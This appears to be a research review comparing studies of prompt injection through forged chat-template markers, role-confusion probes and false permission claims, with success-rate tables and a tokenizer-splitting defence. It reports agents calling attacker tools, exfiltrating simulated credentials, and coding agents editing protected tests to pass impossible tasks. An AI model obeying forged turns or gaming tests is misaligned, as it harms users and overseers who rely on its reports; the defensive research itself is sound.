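| Reserved | Forged template | Each marker is a reserved token |
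| Matched | Identical to Reserved | Each marker is a reserved token, and some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual |
| Split | Identical to Reserved | Each marker is several ordinary word pieces |
| Plaintext | The same instruction with roles labelled in plain words, such as "System:" | Ordinary word pieces |

Splitting the markers makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model. A difference in behaviour between the Reserved and Split versions might therefore come from the longer or oddly divided input rather than from the markers. The Matched version controls for this. It always has exactly as many tokens as the Split version, but the extra tokens come from ordinary words and the markers stay intact.

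The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between the two:

identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

On Llama-3.1-8B, when the attacker seeks direct harm, the Matched attack succeeds 97.8% of the time and the Split attack 39.7%. Zhan and colleagues report a difference of 58.2 percentage points (95% interval 53.0 to 63.3), calculated before rounding.

Each figure in the next table averages three to five runs on the same 400 cases. The temperature was zero, but the server grouped requests differently each time, which slightly changed the arithmetic. As a result, 0.8% to 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped between identical runs. The researchers therefore counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run.

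| Model | Attacker's aim | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | +58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | +50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | +60.0 |
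| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | +65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | +58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | +39.3 |

The extra tokens make almost no difference, since Reserved and Matched are never more than 1.7 points apart. The reserved tokens make a large difference on every model except Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the forged template without its reserved tokens works less well than plain words, so if the operator had turned on splitting, an attacker would have done better to type "System:" than to copy the template exactly.

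For Llama-3.1, some of the gap in the table may come from disturbing the text around the marker. The Matched control breaks up words at the start of the tool result, some distance from the first marker. When the researchers instead broke up the words just after a marker, the attack on Llama-3.1 lost 14.5 points on direct harm, and the gap shrank from 58.2 to 44.1. On the other models, the attack lost at most 2.7 points with this change. The gaps also persisted with two other samples of cases and with different serving software.

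### Why Qwen3-8B differs

In the direct-harm tests, Qwen3-8B complies with 20.4% of the plain-word attacks and 75.3% of those with split markers, so the text of the markers adds 55 points without any reserved tokens. In the data-theft tests, attacks with split markers succeed 89.5% of the time. A reserved token could add about 10 points at most, so the tiny gap there is partly a ceiling effect.

How much a marker's exact spelling matters depends on the model. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, leaving its length and number of tokens unchanged, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points. It fell by 10 points on the larger Qwen3-32B and 4 on GLM-4.5, barely changed on Seed-OSS, and rose by 3 points on Llama-3.1.

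Qwen3-8B seems to use its reasoning to recognize that a split marker is meant to be a marker. It normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, but a setting in its chat template can turn this off. In one experiment, the researchers ran the direct-harm cases with and without reasoning.

| Reasoning | Reserved | Matched | Split | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 84.3 | 83.5 | 74.7 | +8.8 |
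| Off | 86.8 | 85.5 | 35.7 | +49.8 |

Without reasoning, the attack with reserved tokens works as well as it does with reasoning, but the attack with split markers succeeds less than half as often. In most of the lost cases, the model no longer calls any tool; the share of split-marker replies without a tool call rises from 25% to 64%. The gap between the two attacks also grows on data theft, from 0.4 to 26.2 points, and on Qwen3-32B the direct-harm gap roughly doubles to 34.7 points. GLM-4.5 is less informative because its success rate with split markers was only about 12% to begin with.

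These results suggest that a model is more likely to follow a planted request when it reasons first, though one might expect reasoning to make it more suspicious. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern earlier. They tested four attacks on Alibaba's Qwen-Flash in four AgentDojo settings, and turning reasoning on raised the attacker's success in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both groups tested mostly Qwen models, so the pattern may not hold for models whose developers trained them to reason about who wrote an instruction.

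### Does the word "system" carry the authority?

A forged system turn contains both turn markers and the name of a high-authority role. If the name causes the forgery's effect on compliance, a forged user turn should have a smaller effect. To test this, Zhan and colleagues replaced "system" with "user" in the forged block and remeasured the identity gap.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Gap, forged user turn | Gap, forged system turn |
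|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | +8.3 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | +55.2 | +57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | +48.3 | +50.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | +34.1 | +59.0 |

On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, the gap between Matched and Split changes by less than 3 points when the turn names the other role, so the reserved tokens add about the same amount for both roles. This doesn't show that forging one role succeeds as often as forging the other, since the Matched and Split rates could both have risen or fallen by the same amount.

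GLM-4.5's success rate with reserved tokens stays level when the role changes. The model looks like an exception because its split user marker works much better (35.8%) than its split system marker (11.4%), which narrows the gap between reserved and split markers. GLM-4.5's template also has a separate reserved marker for each role, so changing the role changes the marker too. Qwen3's template uses the same marker for every turn and writes the role's name after it in ordinary text.

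A second experiment measured success rates directly, using a forged block with an invented assistant reply followed by the attacker's instruction in a user turn. This block succeeded in 100.0% of direct-harm cases on Llama-3.1 and 94.1% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 98.2% and 84.8% for the original block with its system turn. The results show that an attacker can succeed without the word "system", but they don't prove that a user turn is stronger, because the assistant reply may have helped.

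That is consistent with the instruction hierarchy. Users are entitled to give the agent tasks, so a forged user turn gives the attacker enough authority unless the genuine system prompt forbids the request. The word "system" should matter more when the company's rules prohibit the action, as in the earlier example of the supplier's bank account, but none of these tests isolated that situation.

The choice of role seems to matter when the alternative is a role with no authority. One forged block closed a tool response and opened another, so it stayed in the tool's role. It succeeded less often than the forged system turn on all four models tested. The gap ranged from 18 points on Qwen3-32B to 51 on GLM-4.5. The two blocks use different markers, so the role may not account for the whole difference.

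Attacks in ordinary words offer some further evidence. Deng and colleagues compared several on AgentDojo, averaging results over eight models. A planted instruction labeled "system message" succeeded in 3.93% of cases, so the label clearly did little by itself. A polite message signed as the user succeeded in 39.86%, but the signature can't be credited with the whole difference, because that message was also longer and promised that the agent could return to the original task afterwards.

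Genuine role tags can affect other kinds of behaviour. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed identical content under different genuine roles and found that the role influenced whether models openly flagged an error. Flagging an error differs from obeying a planted request, but the result is a reason not to treat role names as irrelevant in general.

### Replacing the vector

The identity gap compares one reserved token with several word pieces. The reserved token could have an advantage because of its particular vector or because a marker works better as a single token. To separate these explanations, Zhan and colleagues kept the Reserved sequence at its full length and replaced only the vector at each marker position. This is a test of the mechanism, since an attacker who can send only text couldn't replace vectors. The table gives success rates on all 510 direct-harm cases.

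| Vector at each marker position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Average of the vectors for its word pieces | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| Vector of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| Vector of a different reserved token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| For comparison: markers split into word pieces | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama-3.1, occupying a single token position is not enough to give the attack its full strength, since the averaged vector does so and still leaves the attack 40 points short. The marker's own vector isn't necessary either, because the vector of a similar ordinary token restores the attack completely. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, except that the ordinary token's vector doesn't help. However, the reserved and split versions differ by only 6 points on that model, so there is little difference to explain.

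The researchers explain the effect by how models are trained. In training conversations, developers use reserved markers only at real turn boundaries, so the model learns to treat the marker's vector as a signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. A forged marker with the same vector triggers the same response. This explanation only partly fits the results of substituting a different reserved token. The substitute normally marks the end of a text on Qwen3-8B and a call to a built-in tool on Llama-3.1. Neither token opens a turn, but both work about as well as the real marker. Perhaps any vector that resembles a control token's signals a break, and the model then uses the remaining text, including the role's name, to infer what kind of turn comes next.

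If models learn the signal from conversations, a model without that training should not respond to it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on three base models, which have learned only to continue text, and on the instruction-tuned version that each model's developer made from it. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so the researchers could not count their tool calls. Instead, they supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the scores, called logits, that the model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool as the next word. Each one-point difference in logits multiplies the odds between the two tools by about 2.7.

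In all three pairs, tuning made the reserved marker more favourable to the attacker. The advantage of Matched over Split went from 0.15 to 7.82 logits on Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 on Seed-OSS-36B. The reserved marker had no clear advantage in any base model, and the split marker had the advantage in two. The direction of the change supports the account, but the sizes of the advantages after tuning don't match the attack results. Seed-OSS has about half of Qwen3-8B's advantage in logits but about seven times its identity gap on direct harm. The test also can't isolate which part of the developers' tuning is responsible.

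### Full tasks on AgentDojo

The identity gaps are smaller on AgentDojo, which scores whole tasks, than on InjecAgent, which scores a single tool call. Over 409 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, Zhan and colleagues found a gap of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B (95% interval 7.5 to 13.1) and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B (4.7 to 9.1). The Qwen3-8B gap varies widely by setting, from 2.2 points in banking to 27.4 in travel booking.

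These are also the two models with the smallest gaps on InjecAgent. A second, smaller test covered Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS. In AgentDojo's banking setting, splitting the markers reduced the attacker's success rate from 19.1% to 6.7% on Llama-3.1 and from 22.1% to 7.5% on Seed-OSS. These drops of 12 and 15 points are far smaller than the roughly 58 points on InjecAgent, mainly because the attack succeeds less often on AgentDojo even when the markers are intact. Splitting prevents about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on each model, roughly the same proportion as on InjecAgent. The attacker's low success rate on Llama-3.1 may again reflect the model's limited competence, since it completed only about a quarter of the users' own banking tasks during the attack.

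### A contrary result

Deng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026. In their method, structural template injection, each forged template closes the tool's turn, adds an invented assistant reply, and opens a user turn with the attacker's request. Their automated search, Phantom, starts from 78 known chat templates, generates more than 20,000 variants, and uses earlier results to choose which to try next.

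Phantom's average success rate on AgentDojo was 79.76%, compared with 54.09% for the unaltered template of a related open model and 39.86% for the best attack in ordinary words. The 79.76% average includes an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2; for the seven closed models alone, the average was 78.0%. The researchers also tried Phantom on 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and reported 70 vulnerabilities. These results show that forged templates work, but they don't explain why.

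To find out why, Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on cases where Phantom had succeeded and a plain injection had failed. They altered the forged template in several ways and measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call.

| Change to the template | Probability of the attacker's call |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00% |
| Markers split into single characters | 99.99% |
| Angle brackets replaced with their HTML codes | 46.29% |
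| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

The earlier study concluded that the attack depends on text laid out like tags, not on reserved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, both it and the later experiment found that the marker's text matters. The two groups disagree about whether the reserved token adds anything.

Zhan and colleagues also split the markers into single characters, which reduced the attack's rate of actual tool calls on Qwen3-8B by 54 points. They then measured the probability on their own cases, using what they understood to be the earlier group's method. With split markers, it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1. They attribute the null result to a ceiling, since a reserved token can barely raise a probability that is already above 99% with split markers. The change on Qwen3-8B is hard to see in percentages but considerable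 when expressed as odds, which fell from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1.

The ceiling is real, but it doesn't explain why so many attacks failed despite a probability of 99.86%. The likely reason is that Zhan and colleagues supplied the beginning of a tool call and then measured which tool the model would name. With the call already begun, the model can't reason first or choose to call no tool. In the experiment without reasoning, most attacks with split markers failed because the model called no tool. It's unclear whether Deng and colleagues did exactly the same in their earlier work, because they describe their measure once as the probability of the token that opens a tool call and once as the probability of the target call.

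Deng and colleagues' choice of cases doesn't seem to explain a null result. When Zhan and colleagues applied the same selection to their own direct-harm data, the identity gap on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Deng and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning by default in their main experiments, but that wouldn't explain a null result either, because it should widen the gap.

The design of the forged message might explain part of the null result. The block described above, with an invented assistant reply and a user turn, has the same three parts as Phantom's templates. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded in 94.1% of cases with reserved tokens and 94.7% with ordinary word pieces, so the later experiment also found no identity gap here. It didn't test single characters with this block. On Llama-3.1, the block's success rate fell from 100.0% with reserved tokens to 45.4% with ordinary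 word pieces. The null result may therefore be partly correct for Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't extend to Llama-3.1.

### What the tokenizer option protects

A server's operator chooses the tokens, so they can keep reserved ones out of untrusted text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation, for the most widely used library of open models, describes an option that does this, split_special_tokens, which is off by default. Turning it on for a tool result produces the Split condition, which reduced the success rate of direct-harm attacks on Llama-3.1 from 98.2% to 39.7%.

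The operator can't turn the option on for the whole prompt because it would also break up the genuine markers, so the trusted and untrusted parts must be converted to tokens separately. Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that does this without retraining the model. It changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Performance did not fall significantly on 57 legitimate tasks, though the test could have missed a loss of less than about 14 points.

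The standard option splits only the tokens that a developer has declared special in the tokenizer's configuration. Many models also have tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or a tool's response begins and ends. Developers often register these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, and the option then leaves them whole. If an attacker types the marker that ends a tool's response, the model receives the genuine token.

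Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option misses at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could insert, counting the markers around a model's reasoning. The affected families include Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. The option misses no such tokens in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

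The omission matters, though less than leaving a role marker unprotected would. The forged second tool response mentioned earlier contains only tokens that the option misses, and its identity gap was 11.7 points on Qwen3-8B, 19.9 on Qwen3-32B, 15.7 on GLM-4.5 and 9.4 on Seed-OSS. An operator who relied on the option would block the stronger role-marker forgery but let this one through with its reserved tokens intact.

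Even complete coverage would not stop every attack. According to Zhan and colleagues, an attacker who adapts to the defence can recover much of the lost effect without using any reserved marker. Filters that delete tag-like text have a similar weakness. In AgentDojo's workplace setting, Deng and colleagues' attack on Qwen-Flash succeeded 50.00% of the time with such a filter and 55.84% without it. Token splitting should therefore stop attackers who copy a template unchanged, but it is not a reliable defence against those who keep experimenting.

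Zhan and colleagues did not test hosted APIs, the services through which most companies use closed models. These services convert text into tokens where the customer can't see it. Some reject typed markers, and others may split them or convert them into reserved tokens. The researchers did compare their success rates with those from *ChatInject*, which used hosted models, and noted that GLM-4.5's rate was 71.5% in both. But *ChatInject*'s figure comes from seven-turn dialogues, not a single forged instruction, and its Qwen-3 model has 235 billion parameters, while theirs has 8 billion. The match on GLM-4.5 is therefore no evidence that the hosts passed on reserved tokens, and the share of *ChatInject*'s effect that came from those tokens is still unknown.

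## Role confusion: text that sounds like a privileged speaker

An attacker can also leave out the markers and write in the style of a user or a system prompt. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that such imitation is the main reason prompt injection works. In their account, a model infers who wrote a passage mostly from how it sounds, then gives the passage the authority of the role it resembles. They call this mistake role confusion.

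The evidence comes from measuring, inside the model, which role a piece of text seems to have. This measure predicts compliance well, but it is less clear that it explains compliance. The claim that style outweighs role markers is also hard to reconcile with the token experiment.

### How a role probe works

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. This vector reflects what the model has computed about that token and the text before it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these vectors.

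A probe trained on ordinary conversations could identify the speaker from style alone, since users tend to ask questions and models tend to write tidy answers. Ye and colleagues avoided this by giving every role the same text:

1. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of text that contain no chat formatting.
2. They placed each passage between the markers of each role in turn (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool), which produced about 1,250 sequences per model.
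3. They ran the sequences through the model and kept the hidden states of the passage, but not those of the markers.
4. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the hidden state of a single token.

Because the same passage appears under every role, the classifier can succeed only by detecting the trace that the markers leave on the tokens between them. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, the trained probe gives a probability for each role. The probability for the user role is the token's Userness:

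Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

Toolness and Systemness are the equivalents for the tool and system roles. Ye and colleagues mostly report results from the middle layer. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on both unseen neutral passages and real, correctly marked conversations, a kind of text it had not been trained on.

### When markers and style disagree

In their first demonstration, Ye and colleagues ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning tokens scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role. With all markers removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation between user markers, the average was again 85%, and Userness was only 2%.

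A larger test was closer to what happens when an agent reads a planted instruction. The researchers placed 200 conversations between tool markers, so that users' messages appeared to be tool output. The table gives the average scores for the users' text, in percent.

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
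| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Userness falls by only 3 to 12 points when the text is placed between tool markers. It would fall to near zero if the markers determined the score. The markers do have some effect, raising Toolness from at most 5.3% to between 9% and 20%. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to shift, and its score for the assistant role stayed at or above 85% on all four models.

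These scores show that style and markers affect the same feature of the hidden states, and that style affects it more. They don't show that the model has lost the information about where the text came from, because the probe has to divide 100% among the roles and has no option for "a user's style in a tool's turn". Another feature that this probe doesn't measure could still encode that a passage is tool output.

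For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens into the text. On gpt-oss-20b, the prompt's Systemness was about 5%, while that of unmarked text at the beginning approached 100%. If other models behave similarly, a planted instruction labelled "system message" may have done so poorly in Deng and colleagues' tests partly because it came too late in the conversation to resemble a system prompt.

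Genuine system markers had only a small effect on Ye and colleagues' probe, but they do affect what gpt-oss-20b does. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. They compared how often a model followed an instruction in the system prompt with how often it followed the same instruction when both were in the user's message. Putting the instruction in the system prompt raised the rate by 20 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b and 45 on Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 on Llama-3.1-8B.

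### Planted commands in web pages

In the main agent experiment, Ye and colleagues planted the same command in a web page each time and changed only the text around it. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had access to a command line and a folder containing a file of simulated credentials. Its user asked it to summarize the page, which contained the command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers wrote 212 wrappers for the command. Of these, 73 stated in ordinary words where the command came from, 42 used headers from 14 other models' chat templates, 67 used variations on such headers, and 30 gave no sign of a role.

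They ran 1,000 trials with random combinations of wrapper and page, and measured the Userness of the command alone, without the wrapper or the rest of the page. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of trials in the group with the highest. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

The 68-point spread is a measure of how much the framing of a request can matter on this model. It isn't the cue effect of any particular claim, because it compares the most user-like trials with the least user-like ones, whatever their wrappers were. To separate Userness from the claimed role, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

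log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the wrapper names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

The baseline is a wrapper that names the assistant. A rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the estimated odds of success by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.4), so Userness predicts success even among wrappers that claim the same role. The interval accounts for the 1,000 trials not being fully independent, since each wrapper appeared in about five of them.

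Another experiment used 100 Wikipedia pages, each with a planted command written as if the user had sent it. These commands succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

Writing like a user was thus not enough to make most of the models comply. Ye and colleagues believe these models resist because they have memorized common attacks, not because they recognize the text as tool output. The success of imitated reasoning, a less familiar attack, gives some support to this. But the success rates can't rule out that a model also correctly recognizes the source of an ordinary planted command.

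### Does the internal reading explain compliance?

On their project page, Ye and colleagues write that prompt injections are "driven by a flaw" in how models perceive roles. In their conclusion, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), they write only that role confusion "is linked to" prompt injection. The weaker claim fits their evidence better, because they changed the text of the attacks and never edited the hidden states directly.

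Their best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which another model rewrote the attacks' imitated reasoning, keeping the argument but removing its characteristic style. The average probe score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Wording clearly affects compliance here. But the rewording could have lowered the probe score and the success rate independently, in which case the drop in the score didn't cause the drop in success.

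In the regression for planted commands, the role named in the wrapper still predicts compliance when measured Userness is held constant. At a Userness of 20%, the fitted equation gives a success rate of 47% when the wrapper names the user and 17% when it names a tool. Either the claimed role affects compliance partly through something other than the feature the probe measures, or a reading from one layer is too noisy to capture that feature fully.

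In an outside test, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI found the same association in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B and measured how well the Systemness of planted text separated 2,000 attacks on each model from 1,000 harmless inputs. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has higher Systemness than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

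| Measure | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Shift of attention from the user's task to the planted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Successful attacks stood out more in Systemness than failed attacks did, but the difference was small on Gemma 4. The attention measure identified successful attacks better than Systemness did on both models. The choice of attacks may also have exaggerated the result for Gemma 4. To obtain more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced 234 failed attacks on that model with successful versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. The added wording could have raised Systemness by itself. Such replacements made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma 4, but only 7% on Qwen3.6.

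A model can also comply after noticing the danger. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which the agent encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but still failed to take defensive action. Recognizing a risk differs from identifying the speaker's role, but mistaken perception alone can't easily explain these cases.

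A direct test of the causal claim would change the hidden states and leave the text alone. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Readable Before Actionable*. They use "role" in a narrower sense than "speaker", to mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or material to process. For example, a user may ask the model to perform a calculation or to summarize a note that contains it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role that the probe had seen in training.

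Yu and colleagues then took the average difference between the hidden states for instructions and those for data, and edited the hidden states along that direction. Pushing them away from the instruction end reduced attack success on a set of controlled tasks from 46% to 26%, with no change in accuracy on harmless tasks. In a separate test, it reduced the use of malicious arguments in tool calls from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on legitimate arguments barely changed. These results show that something along this direction influences compliance. But the edit subtracted 32 times the amount by which a state exceeded its normal level, so it may have pushed the model into states that ordinary text would never produce. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, any effect was within sampling error.

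Another of their results makes it doubtful that the direction represents only role. They paired requests for the weather with requests for a calculation, and copied only the component along the role direction from one request's hidden state to the other's. This switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs in layers 18 to 22, but never in layers 8 to 16. Yu and colleagues emphasize that the model represents role in earlier layers than those where edits along the role direction can change its decision. However, both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so if the direction represented only role, the two components should have been nearly equal and copying one over the other should have made little difference. By the later layers, the direction probably also carries information about which tool to use.

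Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a feature can predict a model's behavior very well but have almost no control over it. On Llama-3.1-8B, they could predict whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user with 97% accuracy from its hidden states, compared with 80% from a simple description of the test case. They then tried to make the model follow the system prompt more often by adding different directions to its hidden states. The direction that best separated the two outcomes at the edited layer raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while an average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53.0%.

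These results make it plausible that a model's internal representation of role contributes to compliance, but none of the interventions edited Userness directly. The decisive test would lower the Userness of one planted command inside the model, without changing its text, and count how often the agent still obeys.

### Style and the token experiment

Splitting the reserved control tokens in forged markers removed most of the attack's effect on three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested, which suggests that style does not generally outweigh markers. Capitalizing the split markers, which changes only their spelling, reduced the attack's effect by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but by less than 10 on the other models.

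A small loss from capitalization is ambiguous, because a model might recognize a capitalized marker as easily as the original. Another comparison in the same study makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. When the researchers replaced the reserved markers with meaningless strings of the same length and similar appearance, the attack lost 52 points on Llama-3.1, 45 on GLM-4.5 and 55 on Seed-OSS, slightly less than it lost when they split the real markers. On these models, a split copy of the real marker was therefore no more effective than a nonsense marker. On Qwen3-8B, the attack lost 43 points with the nonsense strings but only 8 with the split markers, so the real spelling mattered a great deal on that model.

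The models do differ, but that can't fully account for the disagreement, since the two groups had no models in common. The difference also isn't simply a trait of the Qwen family, because capitalization mattered much less on Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest Userness under tool markers of the four models Ye and colleagues probed.

More of the disagreement comes from what each group varied. Ye and colleagues use "style" to mean the wording of a whole passage, and they extend the argument to the passage's position and to any statement about its source. Zhan and colleagues kept the attacker's request unchanged and altered only the markers around it. Their experiment shows that reserved tokens can greatly increase compliance with a given request, but it can't show how much the request's own style contributes. Even their version without markers labels the roles in plain words, which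 Ye and colleagues would count as a cue.

The markers also served different purposes in the two experiments. In Ye and colleagues' style tests, genuine tool markers enclosed a long stretch of text with no competing markers. In the token experiment, a forged marker just before the attacker's request signalled a new turn. A model could give little weight to a tool marker far back in the conversation and a lot to a new one right next to the request. The two accounts are compatible on one point, since the attacker's cue overrode the genuine boundary in both experiments.

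The measures also differ in timing. A role probe reads the hidden states while the model is still processing its input, whereas Zhan and colleagues counted tool calls, which come later. Split markers lost much of their effect on Qwen3-8B when the model did not write out its reasoning, so some of the influence of text on behaviour may arise only after a role probe has taken its reading.

"Style outweighs tags" therefore fairly describes the probe results on four models, but it is too strong as a general rule about what makes an agent obey. The agent experiment doesn't establish that rule either, because changing the wrapper can change the tokens as well as the text. One of the five wrappers with the highest Userness copied gpt-oss-20b's own markers, with the role's name in capitals, so the model may have received genuine reserved tokens, depending on the tokenizer's settings.

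Applying role probes to both versions of the same forged turn could help settle whether role confusion is the mechanism. If it is, the attacker's request should score much higher for a privileged role on Llama-3.1 when the markers are reserved tokens than when they are word pieces. On Qwen3-8B, the two scores should be close.

### Why a foreign template might work

The same distinction may explain why closed models in *ChatInject* responded to templates from other companies' models, though neither study tested this explanation. A tokenizer normally reserves tokens only for its own model's markers. Another family's markers would then arrive as ordinary word pieces, and the model could respond to them only by recognizing their text or general layout.

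In Ye and colleagues' ranking of wrappers, a user header in Qwen3's format produced the highest Userness on gpt-oss-20b. Headers in the formats of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models were also in the top five. gpt-oss-20b probably had no reserved tokens for these markers, since they belong to other models, but it may have learned what they mean from the many chat templates in public code and documentation.

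Closed models may have learned the same thing, or their secret templates could share some strings with the open ones, as Kimi-K2's does with Qwen-3's. A shared string could then become a reserved token. Ordinary tokens can also have vectors close to that of a reserved marker. Zhan and colleagues searched for replacement markers that contained no reserved tokens, and the best one on Llama-3.1 had vectors close to those of the original marker. It succeeded in 92.2% of cases, compared with 52.8% for the best of six simple respellings.

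Simple recognition also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o responded strongly to Qwen-3's template but hardly at all to Llama-4's, since both templates are public. Recognizing the text probably accounts for some of the transfer, but only the companies that host these models can see which tokens the forged markers became.

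## A false permission claim given to three coding agents of 2026

An attacker can also claim, in an ordinary sentence, that someone has approved the action. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested a false claim of this kind on three recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents edited a protected file in only 3 of 202 episodes, but all three edits followed the false claim.

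### Repairs with an impossible test

The tasks come from a benchmark of software repairs that an agent can complete only by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built the benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, by taking real bugs from open-source projects and having a model alter the tests that check each repair. In the version Zhang used, the tests contradict each other. A simplified example would require f(2) to equal 4 on one line and 5 on the next.

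Zhang chose seven of these repairs, one each from Astropy, Django, Matplotlib, Xarray, Pytest, Scikit-learn and Sphinx. Each also contains a bug that the agent can fix. The agent should fix the bug, leave the contradictory test alone, and either report the problem or stop. An episode ends when the agent stops or refuses, or after 50 turns. Zhang counts a protected edit whenever the agent writes to the protected test, even if it later undoes the change.

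This count of test edits leaves out other ways to cheat, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected result. Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wide mix of methods, while Claude models mostly edited the tests. If Sol resembles its predecessors, the count will miss some of its cheating.

Older models often cheated on such tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory repairs, but on only 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a human. Zhang's agents could always ask for clarification, escalate to a human or stop. That may partly explain why none of them edited a test in the default condition, which left the baseline at its minimum of zero.

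### Where the claim appears and whom it names

The claim, in the first user message, is that the agent has clearance to change the protected tests for this task. The clearance is described as a grant from a human principal, and the claim is signed "principal" without naming a person, company or office.

The claim is invalid because the system prompt, which outranks the user's message, forbids any change to the tests. The experiment therefore measures whether a user message can override a rule in the system prompt. The same claim might have less effect in a web page or a message from a peer agent.

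The default message is a good control because it also says that the tests contradict each other and mentions altering them as an option outside the agent's scope. The version with the claim only adds the permission and changes the signature from "archived_record" to "principal".

Two other messages describe a precedent in which a peer called Agent-22 altered the tests and reported the task complete. One adds that no penalty was recorded, and the other adds that the change was blocked and reverted as a violation.

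Zhang combined these four messages with three configurations:

- **Strict prompt, typed tools.** The system prompt puts the tests out of scope. To change a file, the agent must write out a patch.
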